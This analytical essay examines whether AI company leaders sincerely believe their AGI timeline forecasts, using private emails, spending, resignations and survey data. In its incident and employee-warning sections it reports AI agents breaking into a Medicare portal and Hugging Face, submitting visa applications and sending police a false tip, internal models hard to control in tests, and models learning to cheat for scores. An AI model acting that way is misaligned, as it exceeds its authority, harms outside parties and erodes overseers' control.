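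Officials acted on what these models could already do, and nobody restricted a company for predicting AGI by 2027. The action is therefore direct evidence that a developer can face restrictions when officials believe its claims about danger, but only indirect evidence about timelines. A developer might still reason that officials who expect AGI within two years will look harder for reasons to intervene.

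The cost to Anthropic was also temporary. Investors had valued it at $965 billion before the controls, and in November they valued it at $1.5 trillion. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments", but it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair process set out in law. A company that wanted above all to calm officials would probably have left out the second point.

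### Altman's gentle singularity

In June 2025, a month after telling senators that prior approval of AI models would be disastrous, Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*, a short essay on superintelligence. "Singularity" is an old term for the point at which machines exceed human abilities and progress becomes extremely fast. Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He expected systems that could work out new insights to arrive in 2026, and thought robots able to do real-world tasks might follow in 2027.

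Altman played down what living through AI's arrival would be like, not how soon it would come. He thought it would probably feel "impressive but manageable", and he expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but the world would be getting rich so fast that it could consider policies it had never been able to afford.

By the definition used here, Altman didn't understate his timeline. But reassuring an official about consequences can have the same effect as giving a later date, because an official who accepts a short timeline but expects little disruption may reasonably do nothing. In the earlier example, where preparation cost $1 billion, persuading the government that the loss would be $2 billion instead of $10 billion would raise the probability needed to justify preparing from 10 percent to 50 percent.

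Altman argued that the transition to advanced AI would be gentle. He pointed out that in 2020 a prediction of something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded extraordinary, yet people had got used to it quickly. This fairly describes the previous five years, but he also wrote that AI might soon do a decade's worth of research in a year, or even a month. If it did, society would have far less time to adapt than it had with ChatGPT, so past experience would be a poor guide.

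Readers noticed the essay's soothing tone. The newsletter fasterplease, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, called it a serious piece meant to persuade as well as inform, starting with the title. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts but objected that he was trying to convince people everything would be fine when the default outcome was the opposite. Both readings are compatible with Altman being sincere. He also kept to his view of the pace. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 he said he was thinking, for the first time in more than a decade, about "what is the next thing" after superintelligence.

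Altman's dismissal of the term "AGI" bears more directly on dates. In August 2025 he told CNBC that it was "not a super useful term" because people used several definitions, and that one based on the share of the world's work AI could do was unreliable because work keeps changing. The problem is real, but he raised it at a convenient time. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which disappointed many users, and without an agreed definition of AGI nobody could hold him to his forecast that it would probably arrive by January 2029.

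OpenAI was renegotiating its contract with Microsoft at the time, which counts against a purely strategic explanation. The prospect of AGI was one of its main bargaining strengths in those talks, so belittling the concept could have hurt the company. OpenAI also kept using the term with governments, and its public policy agenda describes its mission as "ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity".

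### Productivity for Australia

OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that American companies were approaching AGI. Four months later it published a paper for Australian policymakers, *AI in Australia* (2025), which opens with improvements in health care, education and productivity and compares AI to electricity. OpenAI's regional policy chief presented similar themes at a closed-door event in Sydney. The company cited research that AI could add A$115 billion a year to the Australian economy by 2030, and recommended tax breaks, according to the business news site Capital Brief. In December it announced a national program, OpenAI for Australia, again emphasizing growth and productivity.

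The difference fits what each government could offer. A race with China could sway Washington, whereas Australia was a potential customer and a site for data centers. The Australian government had also consulted in 2024 on mandatory rules for high-risk AI, and talk of imminent AGI might have strengthened the case for them.

But an economic paper would naturally focus on the economy, and health ministers want to know what AI can do for hospitals. Comparing AI to electricity is also more cautious than it may sound, because factories took decades to reorganize around electricity. OpenAI may have believed that even very capable AI would spread slowly.

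OpenAI's estimate of A$115 billion is about 4 percent of Australia's economy. Altman, its chief executive, thought AGI would probably arrive before 2030, and a minister could have asked whether OpenAI had assumed this in its estimate. If so, OpenAI was predicting a remarkably small effect from a machine that outperforms people at most valuable work. Otherwise, the estimate was for a future without AGI by 2030, which Altman thought unlikely.

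### Jensen Huang against alarm

As the dispute over chip exports showed, Huang needs Nvidia's customers to be excited about AI and governments to be relaxed about it.

In June 2025 Huang told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. Amodei had recently warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Huang said Amodei believed AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it, but Amodei denied ever claiming this. On a podcast in January 2026, Huang complained that stories of doom were scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer. He also said that executives who asked governments for regulation had an obvious conflict of interest, which is true of them and also of Huang.

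Huang's best evidence is about jobs. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they did. AI became good at reading scans, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, who also talk to patients, consult with other doctors and decide what to do about unusual results. Huang is right that automating a task doesn't necessarily eliminate a job. The example is much weaker evidence about AGI, which would by definition be able to do most of a radiologist's other mental work.

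Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has varied more in what he says about AGI's timing than in what he says about its danger. In March 2024 he predicted that AI could pass any human test within five years, but added that AGI might be much further off by other definitions, since scientists don't agree on how the human mind works. The uncertainty is real, but it also lets Nvidia promise customers useful AI soon without giving regulators a clear date for AI that might frighten them. Officials can learn something from Huang about how quickly companies will buy chips, but his reassurance about AGI deserves as much skepticism as a developer's warning.

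### What Anthropic and OpenAI told governments late

Anthropic and OpenAI each waited in 2026 before telling a government what their models had done to its systems.

| | Anthropic and the United States | OpenAI and Australia |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | A model submitted 20 visa applications on a State Department website, one in May and 19 in August | An agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal on June 19, Australian time |
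| When the company knew | Late September | By August 12 |
| When it told the government | October 8 | September 10 |
| Wait after discovery | One to three weeks | At least 29 days |
| High-level contact | Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September | Altman met the acting prime minister in September |

*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the State Department processed none of the applications and that an official said nobody had hacked its systems. Police in Philadelphia also said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on the evening of Friday, October 9. The company described the effects as minimal and said it had withheld the organizations' names at their request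 and to protect their systems.

One official told Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, "They were hiding the ball." Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the agencies once its reviews were complete. A company does need time to establish what happened, and it isn't clear how much Amodei knew when he met Trump. However, Anthropic was also preparing to publish its S-1, and Curi reports that regulators wondered whether AI companies were timing bad news around their stock market listings. But Anthropic had published three more serious incidents on July 30, after confidentially filing its draft S-1. It referred back to them in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

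OpenAI took longer to report a breach by its agent. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent, which lacked the safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending when it broke into the portal and retrieved data that wasn't public. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. The company found the breach while reviewing "billions" of test and training runs, and about four weeks later it emailed an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. The Australian government was responsible for part of the delay, because nobody at the agency read the message for almost 36 hours and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it for nine days.

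Security researchers often report flaws to such inboxes, but OpenAI had been courting Australian leaders for more than a year and knew how to reach them. The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, said Altman hadn't mentioned the breach when they met, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also complained that it had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

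These cases concern incidents, and neither company was hiding a date for AGI. A breach can bring lawsuits and investigations, which give a company reasons to delay disclosure that don't apply to a forecast. The cases still show that officials can meet a developer's chief executive without learning something important that his company already knows, and that they may be months behind on what unreleased models can do. A government that underestimates today's models will probably expect AGI later, even if nobody has given it a misleading forecast.

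### Why understatement is hard to detect

If an executive says that AGI will arrive by the end of 2027 and it doesn't, anyone can quote her in 2028. If she privately expects it by then but says only that the future is uncertain, she has said nothing false whatever happens, and she can claim to be as surprised as everyone else if AGI does arrive in 2027. If she never raises the subject, her critics may have no statement to quote.

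Officials can learn much from a developer's silence only if a developer with something to report would probably have spoken. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company has an internal model able to do a month of research unaided. If a company with such a model would tell her nine times in ten, and one without it would never claim to have it, silence lowers her estimate to about 9 percent. If the company fears export controls and would tell her only one time in ten, silence lowers it only to about 47 percent. Officials who wish AI executives would stop warning of catastrophe, as Curi reports some do, may therefore be making silence less informative.

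The federal statute on false statements also covers concealment, but courts generally require a legal duty to disclose the information, and no federal law obliges a company to say when it expects AGI. Outsiders can't easily test how advanced a developer's models are, because the strongest ones may be in use inside the company long before anyone else can try them. Even the developer may not know everything its models have done. OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal in June, and the company found out in August. After that summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI called voluntary reports insufficient and asked for more visibility into how companies use their models internally.

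These difficulties distort the public record. A journalist can easily find Altman's bold forecasts, but can't search for meetings in which he might have given a date and didn't. Even if developers understated their timelines as often as they overstated them, published quotations would make overstatement look far more common.

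## Private records and costly actions as evidence of sincere belief

Executives' public statements are a poor guide to what they believe. Better evidence comes from forecasts they made before they had a company to finance, messages they didn't expect outsiders to read, and decisions that required them to give something up.

### Forecasts made before there was money in them

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has been forecasting AGI for longer than almost anyone else in the industry. In a 2011 interview, he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10 percent chance by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. He had a company to promote by then, but he had published a similar central date the year before DeepMind was founded. In a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he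 calculated more carefully, 2025 was still the most likely year, but his average was 2028, with a 90 percent chance of arrival between 2018 and 2036. Five weeks earlier, he had ended a talk in London with a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s, according to *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* by Wood (2009), who was in the audience.

Legg had little to gain from this. He wrote under the post that most AGI researchers he knew left the term out of their papers because the academics around them might think they were cranks. He had a small stake, since he had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines and won a $10,000 prize for work in the field. But he didn't seem to want to be right. He answered "Let's hope that he's right" when a commenter told him that a leading cognitive scientist strongly disagreed with his dates.

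Legg still sees a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, but he now specifies minimal AGI, an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which could also match exceptional feats such as devising new scientific theories, three to six years later. If he meant full AGI in 2011, his forecast has slipped by several years, even though the 2028 date hasn't changed.

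Altman's early writing supports his sincerity about AGI's danger rather than its timing. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He feared AGI, then, before he had a company that could profit from saying so. But he found it hard to have a strong opinion on whether it was "ten or one hundred years away", and in a second post he guessed that it was probably still decades off. He came to expect AGI by January 2029 only after he had spent years running OpenAI and watching its models improve, and his early posts can't show whether running the company or seeing that progress changed his mind.

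### What OpenAI's founders wrote to one another

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He later sued Altman and Greg Brockman for more than $130 billion, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages released through the lawsuit and in OpenAI's replies to it.

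| Date | Writer and reader | What the writer said |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Musk to OpenAI's other leaders | The chance that DeepMind creates "a deep mind" will probably pass 10 percent within two to three years |
| July 2017 | Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist, to Musk and Brockman | In as little as four years there could be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" |
| September 2017 | Sutskever and Brockman to Musk and Altman | They had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions |
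| January 2018 | Brockman to Musk | He and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI "can really happen in the next ≤10 years" |
| April 2018 | Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI adviser, to Musk | Staff worried that "the timeline to AGI is sooner than they'd thought before" |

Sutskever was describing when computers would be fast enough. He allowed another two to four years to find the right algorithm, which put AGI between about 2023 and 2025 at the earliest. In the same email, he asked OpenAI's main donor for money to expand the company's cluster from 600 graphics chips to 5,000. The equipment would cost up to $12 million, and running it would cost $5 million to $6 million.

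Two details suggest that he meant it anyway. He admitted that OpenAI was "still missing several key ideas", which a salesman might have left out. He also promised results that Musk could check within weeks, including a complete solution to adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) by the end of August. Distant promises would have been safer if he were knowingly exaggerating.

Brockman's email is the clearest evidence that a short timeline helped to raise money. He told Musk that he and Sutskever could persuade people, and that those people had an appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. He was reporting that the argument worked, so he might have written this whether or not he believed the forecast. In the same email he called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool". He wrote that one way to keep it was to give governments "trusted, unbiased policy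 advice", since officials were said to mistrust what other companies told them. So a little over a year before they announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI's leaders knew that appearing disinterested would help them.

The founders' quarrel over control is better evidence of what they believed than any date they gave for AGI. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk they would give up equity and personal control to work with him. But Zilis noted that they would not negotiate on one demand, an "ironclad" agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Founders who expected an ordinary successful company would have had little reason to risk losing their richest backer over that. However, they also haggled over shares and admitted that success had seemed so "hubristic" that they hadn't seriously considered what it would mean.

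In the same letter, they asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They had worked with him for almost two years and couldn't tell, so an official who meets him for an hour is unlikely to do better.

Musk's messages show that people can slant even private forecasts for a purpose. After estimating DeepMind's chances, he wrote that it was better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, and that he wanted OpenAI to feel great urgency. In November 2015, he told Altman that if he really believed AI was such a threat, "action should follow belief", as Field recounts in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. That month he proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and offered to cover whatever others didn't. By 2017 he was typically giving $5 million a quarter. At that rate, he alone would have needed 50 years to give $1 billion. That August he had his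 money manager withhold the payment while the founders argued about control.

#### Brockman's journal

Musk's lawyers relied most on Brockman's private journal. In 2017 he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). He testified that his stake in OpenAI was now worth almost $30 billion. Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, quotes another line saying it would be "nice to be making the billions". The judge cited the journal when she refused to dismiss the case, according to The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial*. OpenAI accuses Musk of cherry-picking and says the surrounding entries give a very different impression.

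These lines are about wealth and OpenAI's legal structure. They show that Brockman had a financial motive as early as 2017, but not that he doubted AGI was coming. If anything, someone who expected OpenAI to build AGI would have had more reason to think about making billions than someone who expected it to stay a small research lab.

Nobody in the archive privately gives a much later date for AGI than OpenAI was giving in public. That is mildly reassuring, but nearly all the messages date from 2015 to 2019, before Altman's best-known forecasts to Congress. The two sides in the lawsuit also chose much of what outsiders can read. OpenAI, for example, published Sutskever's 2017 email to support its argument that Musk had also wanted a for-profit company. People also kept some subjects out of writing. In December 2018, Altman offered to discuss fundraising and hardware with Musk but said he would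 rather not put either in an email. Musk and Brockman did write about China in July 2017, but Musk worried that it would try to obtain OpenAI's work, not that it had the "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" Altman described to officials that summer.

### Spending that an ordinary optimist might also approve

Anthropic's $518 billion of computing commitments are good evidence of belief in AGI only if someone who doubted AGI would have refused to sign them. Spread evenly over ten years, the commitments come to about $52 billion a year. If Anthropic spent half its revenue on computing, it would need about $104 billion a year in revenue to pay for them. Amazon's cloud business already takes in more than that. An executive who expected AI to become about as big a business as cloud computing but never reach AGI could reasonably have signed the same contracts, especially since most of the money at risk belongs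 to other people.

How a company divides its computing power reveals more about its expectations than the total does. Chips that serve customers earn money from today's models, while chips reserved for research pay off only if future models are much better. A company that expected AGI within two years would want as much research capacity as it could get before then, whereas one that expected steady growth would add capacity as customers' orders came in. Officials could ask for the breakdown by year and purpose, which a company might be willing to give in confidence.

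In his 2017 email, Sutskever estimated that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware. The computing target that OpenAI gave investors in July 2026 was about 86 times that $10 billion figure. Either AGI costs far more than he thought, or most of the money is for something else, such as serving customers.

OpenAI's founders also gave up some possible gains. When they created the for-profit arm in 2019, they capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. The cap is poor evidence that they expected AGI, because very few investments return 100 times their cost, so a doubter would have expected to lose almost nothing by agreeing to it. Altman's decision not to take shares is harder to explain by greed. In 2022 he texted Musk that he had no equity in OpenAI and never had. He may have cared more about the mission, or about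 the power and reputation that came with running the company, and he could have wanted either without expecting AGI soon.

### Resignations and warnings from staff

An employee who expected Anthropic to be an ordinary commercial success had a good reason to stay until it sold shares to the public. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, about two months before the listing. Fortune (2026) reported that he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The cost of resigning depends on the employee's contract, because people usually keep the shares they have already earned and lose the rest. For example, an employee who leaves three years into a $4 million grant spread evenly over four years gives up $1 million.

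Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger risk when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. He expected the refusal to cost him shares that made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the demand and let him keep the shares, but he didn't know it would when he refused. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. It is hard to see why he would have risked this much if he thought OpenAI was merely a promising software company.

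Other departures are weaker evidence. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and became billionaires, so leaving can be a good career move. People also leave for mixed reasons. An Anthropic researcher who resigned in February 2026 amid warnings about AI left partly to write poetry, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). And a resignation only shows what the person who left believed, which may differ from what the chief executive believes.

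More recent evidence comes from current employees. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said the strongest internal models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in tests, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

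Saying that a product is too powerful to sell can be excellent advertising, but saying that the company should stop making new ones is much less useful as marketing. Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would put profit before safety. Her article appeared six days after Anthropic priced its shares, when employees who owned stock had a financial reason to keep quiet. However, anonymity lowered the personal risk of talking, and worried people are more likely than contented ones to call a journalist. Some employees have used their names. Jeremy Hadfield, who manages research products at Anthropic, wrote in a statement attached to a petition that the pace of AI pressures companies "to cut corners on safety".

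Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." But people can fear today's models without expecting AGI soon. Mills writes that the internal models had not yet surpassed people in virtually every field. A researcher could sincerely think a model is too good at hacking to release and still expect AGI to take another ten years.

### Models held back from customers

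In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if models' abilities advanced faster than work on safety. The delay was short. On September 1 OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly, with the strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

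A software company with no opinion about AGI might also have accepted a delay of a few weeks, since a lawsuit or an export order would have done it more harm. OpenAI's agents had already broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and the government had shown in June that it would restrict models it considered dangerous.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic used a stronger, unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding and generating data, and had no plans to sell access to it. A company that expected AI to speed up its own research would want to keep its best tool away from competitors. But Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many experimental versions that it never meant to release, and the model was a smaller improvement over its existing models than Mythos had been.

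Anthropic's most expensive known refusal was over surveillance and autonomous weapons, not timelines. When it held to its limits on those uses, the Defense Department labeled it a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Anthropic showed that it would give up revenue for a principle, which should make officials somewhat readier to believe it in general. But the refusal isn't direct evidence of what it believes about timelines, because a company that thought AGI was impossible could have held the same principle.

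### Offers to accept limits

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and move past each limit only when they could show adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from Jakub Pachocki, by then OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If the probability a model gives each correct next word rises from one in eight to one in four, its perplexity falls from 8 to 4.

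Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on December 4. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks and can improve its skills without making it better at predicting text. Mills reports that this method already teaches models to cheat for higher scores. Kaplan's objections are reasonable, but a company that wanted no limits at all would also criticize the measure. Anthropic would give stronger evidence of sincerity if it proposed a better measure and agreed to be bound by it.

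A company's offer to stop AI development if its competitors also stop has a low expected cost. Suppose that stopping alone for a year would cost the company $50 billion because its customers would leave, but stopping along with every competitor would cost only $5 billion. If it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the others will agree, the offer has an expected cost of $500 million, one percent of the cost of stopping alone. A company that privately thought AGI was 20 years away might pay that for the goodwill of governments.

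A sincere company would make the same offer, because stopping alone would give the lead to competitors it trusts less. The offer is therefore weak evidence of sincere belief. The company would provide better evidence by naming a limit that its own unreleased models had already reached, or by supporting a law that would bind it whatever Chinese developers did.

OpenAI made a conditional promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next 2 years". In March 2025 Anthropic publicly said that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, which seems close to meeting that condition. OpenAI has kept competing. Its leaders may have doubted Anthropic's forecast or values, or not treated the promise as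 binding. OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met, so it can always avoid having to stop.

Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever other companies did, but it dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Critics reasonably took this as proof that the promise had been weaker than it seemed. But the withdrawal is also weak evidence that Anthropic took short timelines seriously. A company that expected to reach the danger point in 2045 could have left the promise in place for years without having to act on it. Anthropic had reason to withdraw it only if it thought it might soon have to pause, or if its lawyers worried about the promise before the company sold shares.

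In November an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed to delays in training a recent model while Anthropic improved security. The delays are more useful evidence than the statement, because "may" does not commit Anthropic to anything.

### Are the warnings an industry ploy?

In *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely argues against the view that executives warn of extinction to sell products or distract legislators. He reasons that if such warnings served the technology industry, the people who profit most from AI would be issuing them. When he wrote, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Nvidia's value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years. Yet Musk was the only current head of a big technology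 company who had explicitly said that AI could end humanity.

The others mostly played down the danger. In 2023 Microsoft's Satya Nadella said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. According to a book by the journalist Cade Metz that Lovely cites, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to ask him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook were endangering the world.

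Lovely also finds that founders became more cheerful as their companies grew. In 2015 Altman said AI would most likely lead to the end of the world. In November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and in a September 2024 essay on AI's future he didn't mention extinction. If alarm were good for business, Lovely would expect founders to sound more alarmed as they gained more to sell. He thinks their statements from a decade ago are probably closest to their real views. An employee at one of the companies told him that in private the concern was usually "quite a genuine" one.

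The best reply is that technology companies have different interests. Microsoft and Amazon can sell AI as a useful office tool, and Nvidia can sell chips to anyone. A young company with large losses needs a grander reason for investors to choose it over Microsoft, so warnings could help OpenAI and Anthropic even if they would hurt Nadella. A reader commenting on Lovely's article similarly suggested that the differences reflected market strategies. The softening also fits this reply, since a startup may need talk of extinction to attract researchers who care about it, then find the same talk awkward once it has customers and lobbyists. Lovely allows that companies may once have needed such fears to attract investors and engineers, but he thinks they no longer do.

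Events since 2024 have weakened his second argument. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that "the risks are clearly here" and called for binding regulation, while OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares (The Next Web, *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*). Anthropic then warned investors of the risk of extinction and still sold its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so the warnings may have hurt its standing with the government but didn't frighten away investors.

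Without assuming a ploy, Belsunces Gonçalves argues that investors and technologists who adopt the goal of reducing existential risk can see an extreme gamble as a moral duty. Someone who sincerely believes that AGI is coming, and that careful people should build it first, has a reason to raise as much money as possible. Lovely makes a strong case that the industry didn't jointly invent the danger. But he doesn't show that AGI companies gain nothing from talking about it, and his evidence is mostly about the danger rather than when AGI will arrive.

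### Why sincere forecasters can still be wrong

Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI would completely solve adversarial examples by the end of August 2017, but it didn't. He seems to have meant what he said. He knew as much about the subject as almost anyone and had nothing obvious to gain from a promise that would fail within seven weeks.

Money can also influence sincere people without their noticing. Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they "realized" during the negotiations that hopes of a financial return had been driving their decisions. They were writing about control of the company, not AGI timelines, but similar motivated reasoning could shape a forecast.

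Proof of sincerity may therefore change an official's estimate very little. Suppose that executives who say AGI is three years away are right 20 percent of the time when they mean it and 10 percent of the time when they don't. An official who is 60 percent sure that an executive is sincere should give the forecast a 16 percent chance of being right. If private emails then make her certain that the executive is sincere, that chance rises only to 20 percent.

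Early forecasts were not influenced by money, but they were still subject to the selection effect. In a comment on Legg's 2009 post, the researcher Carl Shulman asked whether other people with similar expertise would give similar dates. Legg answered that the few suitable people he had asked did, but conceded that there was "quite likely a selection bias" in whom he asked and in who studied all the relevant subjects. By suitable, he meant people who followed theoretical neuroscience, were interested in designing AGI, and were already thinking about "singularity type things". Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and neuroscience who strongly disagreed. Legg replied that Tenenbaum approached the question from cognitive science, which Legg thought unlikely to help, though he admitted that he hadn't had much exposure to the field.

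Legg later used AGI timelines to judge people. He told TIME that he would often bring up how soon AGI could arrive to "see how they react to it", because many found the idea "completely bonkers" and he valued people who could think about it comfortably. An official who had consulted Legg's circle in 2009 would have heard several honest forecasts that matched, and might have counted each as independent confirmation, even though taking AGI seriously was close to a condition for belonging to the circle.

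## Developers' forecasts against independent forecasts and outcomes

One can estimate how far off developers' forecasts are by comparing them with forecasts from people who gain less from being believed, and by checking predictions whose dates have passed. Together, these comparisons show roughly how large the bias could be, though neither measures it exactly.

### What researchers and superforecasters expected

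In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a threshold they called high-level machine intelligence. The respondents' combined forecast was a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047.

Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events, expected a longer wait for AGI. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, 89 of them estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. In November 2025 the institute published the first results from a panel of more than 300 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy. The institute asked them about a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms people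 at most research, creative and office work.

The developers predicted much earlier dates. By April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, as Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) noted in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might overtake people.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 superforecasters | 2022 | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050, 50% by 2081 |
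| 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| The same survey | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| More than 300 experts | November 2025 | The "rapid" scenario | Just under 25% by 2030 |
| Heads of three AI companies | By April 2025 | AGI, by their own definitions | Within five years |

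The gap between the developers' 2030 and the researchers' 2047 is 17 years. A difference in definitions can produce a larger gap without any bias. In Grace's survey, the median forecast for machines doing every occupation was 69 years later than the one for machines doing every task, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add in their RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that different framings of the same definition can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. Anthropic's definition of "powerful AI" is also less demanding than Grace's, because the AI doesn't have to be cheaper than people and only has to do physical work through equipment that a computer can control.

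The 2023 survey was still the most recent large one in early 2026, so people who cite it often compare a developer's latest forecast with what researchers thought before models could reason step by step. Researchers' forecasts were already changing quickly, as the median had been 2060 a year earlier. A fairer comparison uses Hassabis's statement in May 2023 that AGI might come within a decade. The end of that decade is still 14 years before the 2023 survey's median, but he hadn't said exactly what he meant by AGI.

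The survey is also consistent with some of what developers told governments. Researchers who see a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 would have to accept Anthropic's statement to the White House that powerful AI "could emerge" by then, but they would disagree with the company's public post saying it expected this.

### Independent forecasters who rely on the developers

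The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit research group that published *AI 2027*, now expects AGI about as soon as the developers with the shortest timelines do. On November 10, 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee whose timelines were the shortest of the six authors', had given the superhuman researcher only even odds of arriving before 2029.

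The largest single reason for the change was a study of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, so the change is weaker outside confirmation of what Anthropic had been saying than an official might assume. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speedup. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

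Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated from a graph Anthropic released and from employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. An official who hears from Anthropic, METR and the AI Futures Project could therefore count these as three independent sources, even though much of the evidence comes from Anthropic. METR's estimate is more credible than Anthropic's own claims because METR saw the evidence itself, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

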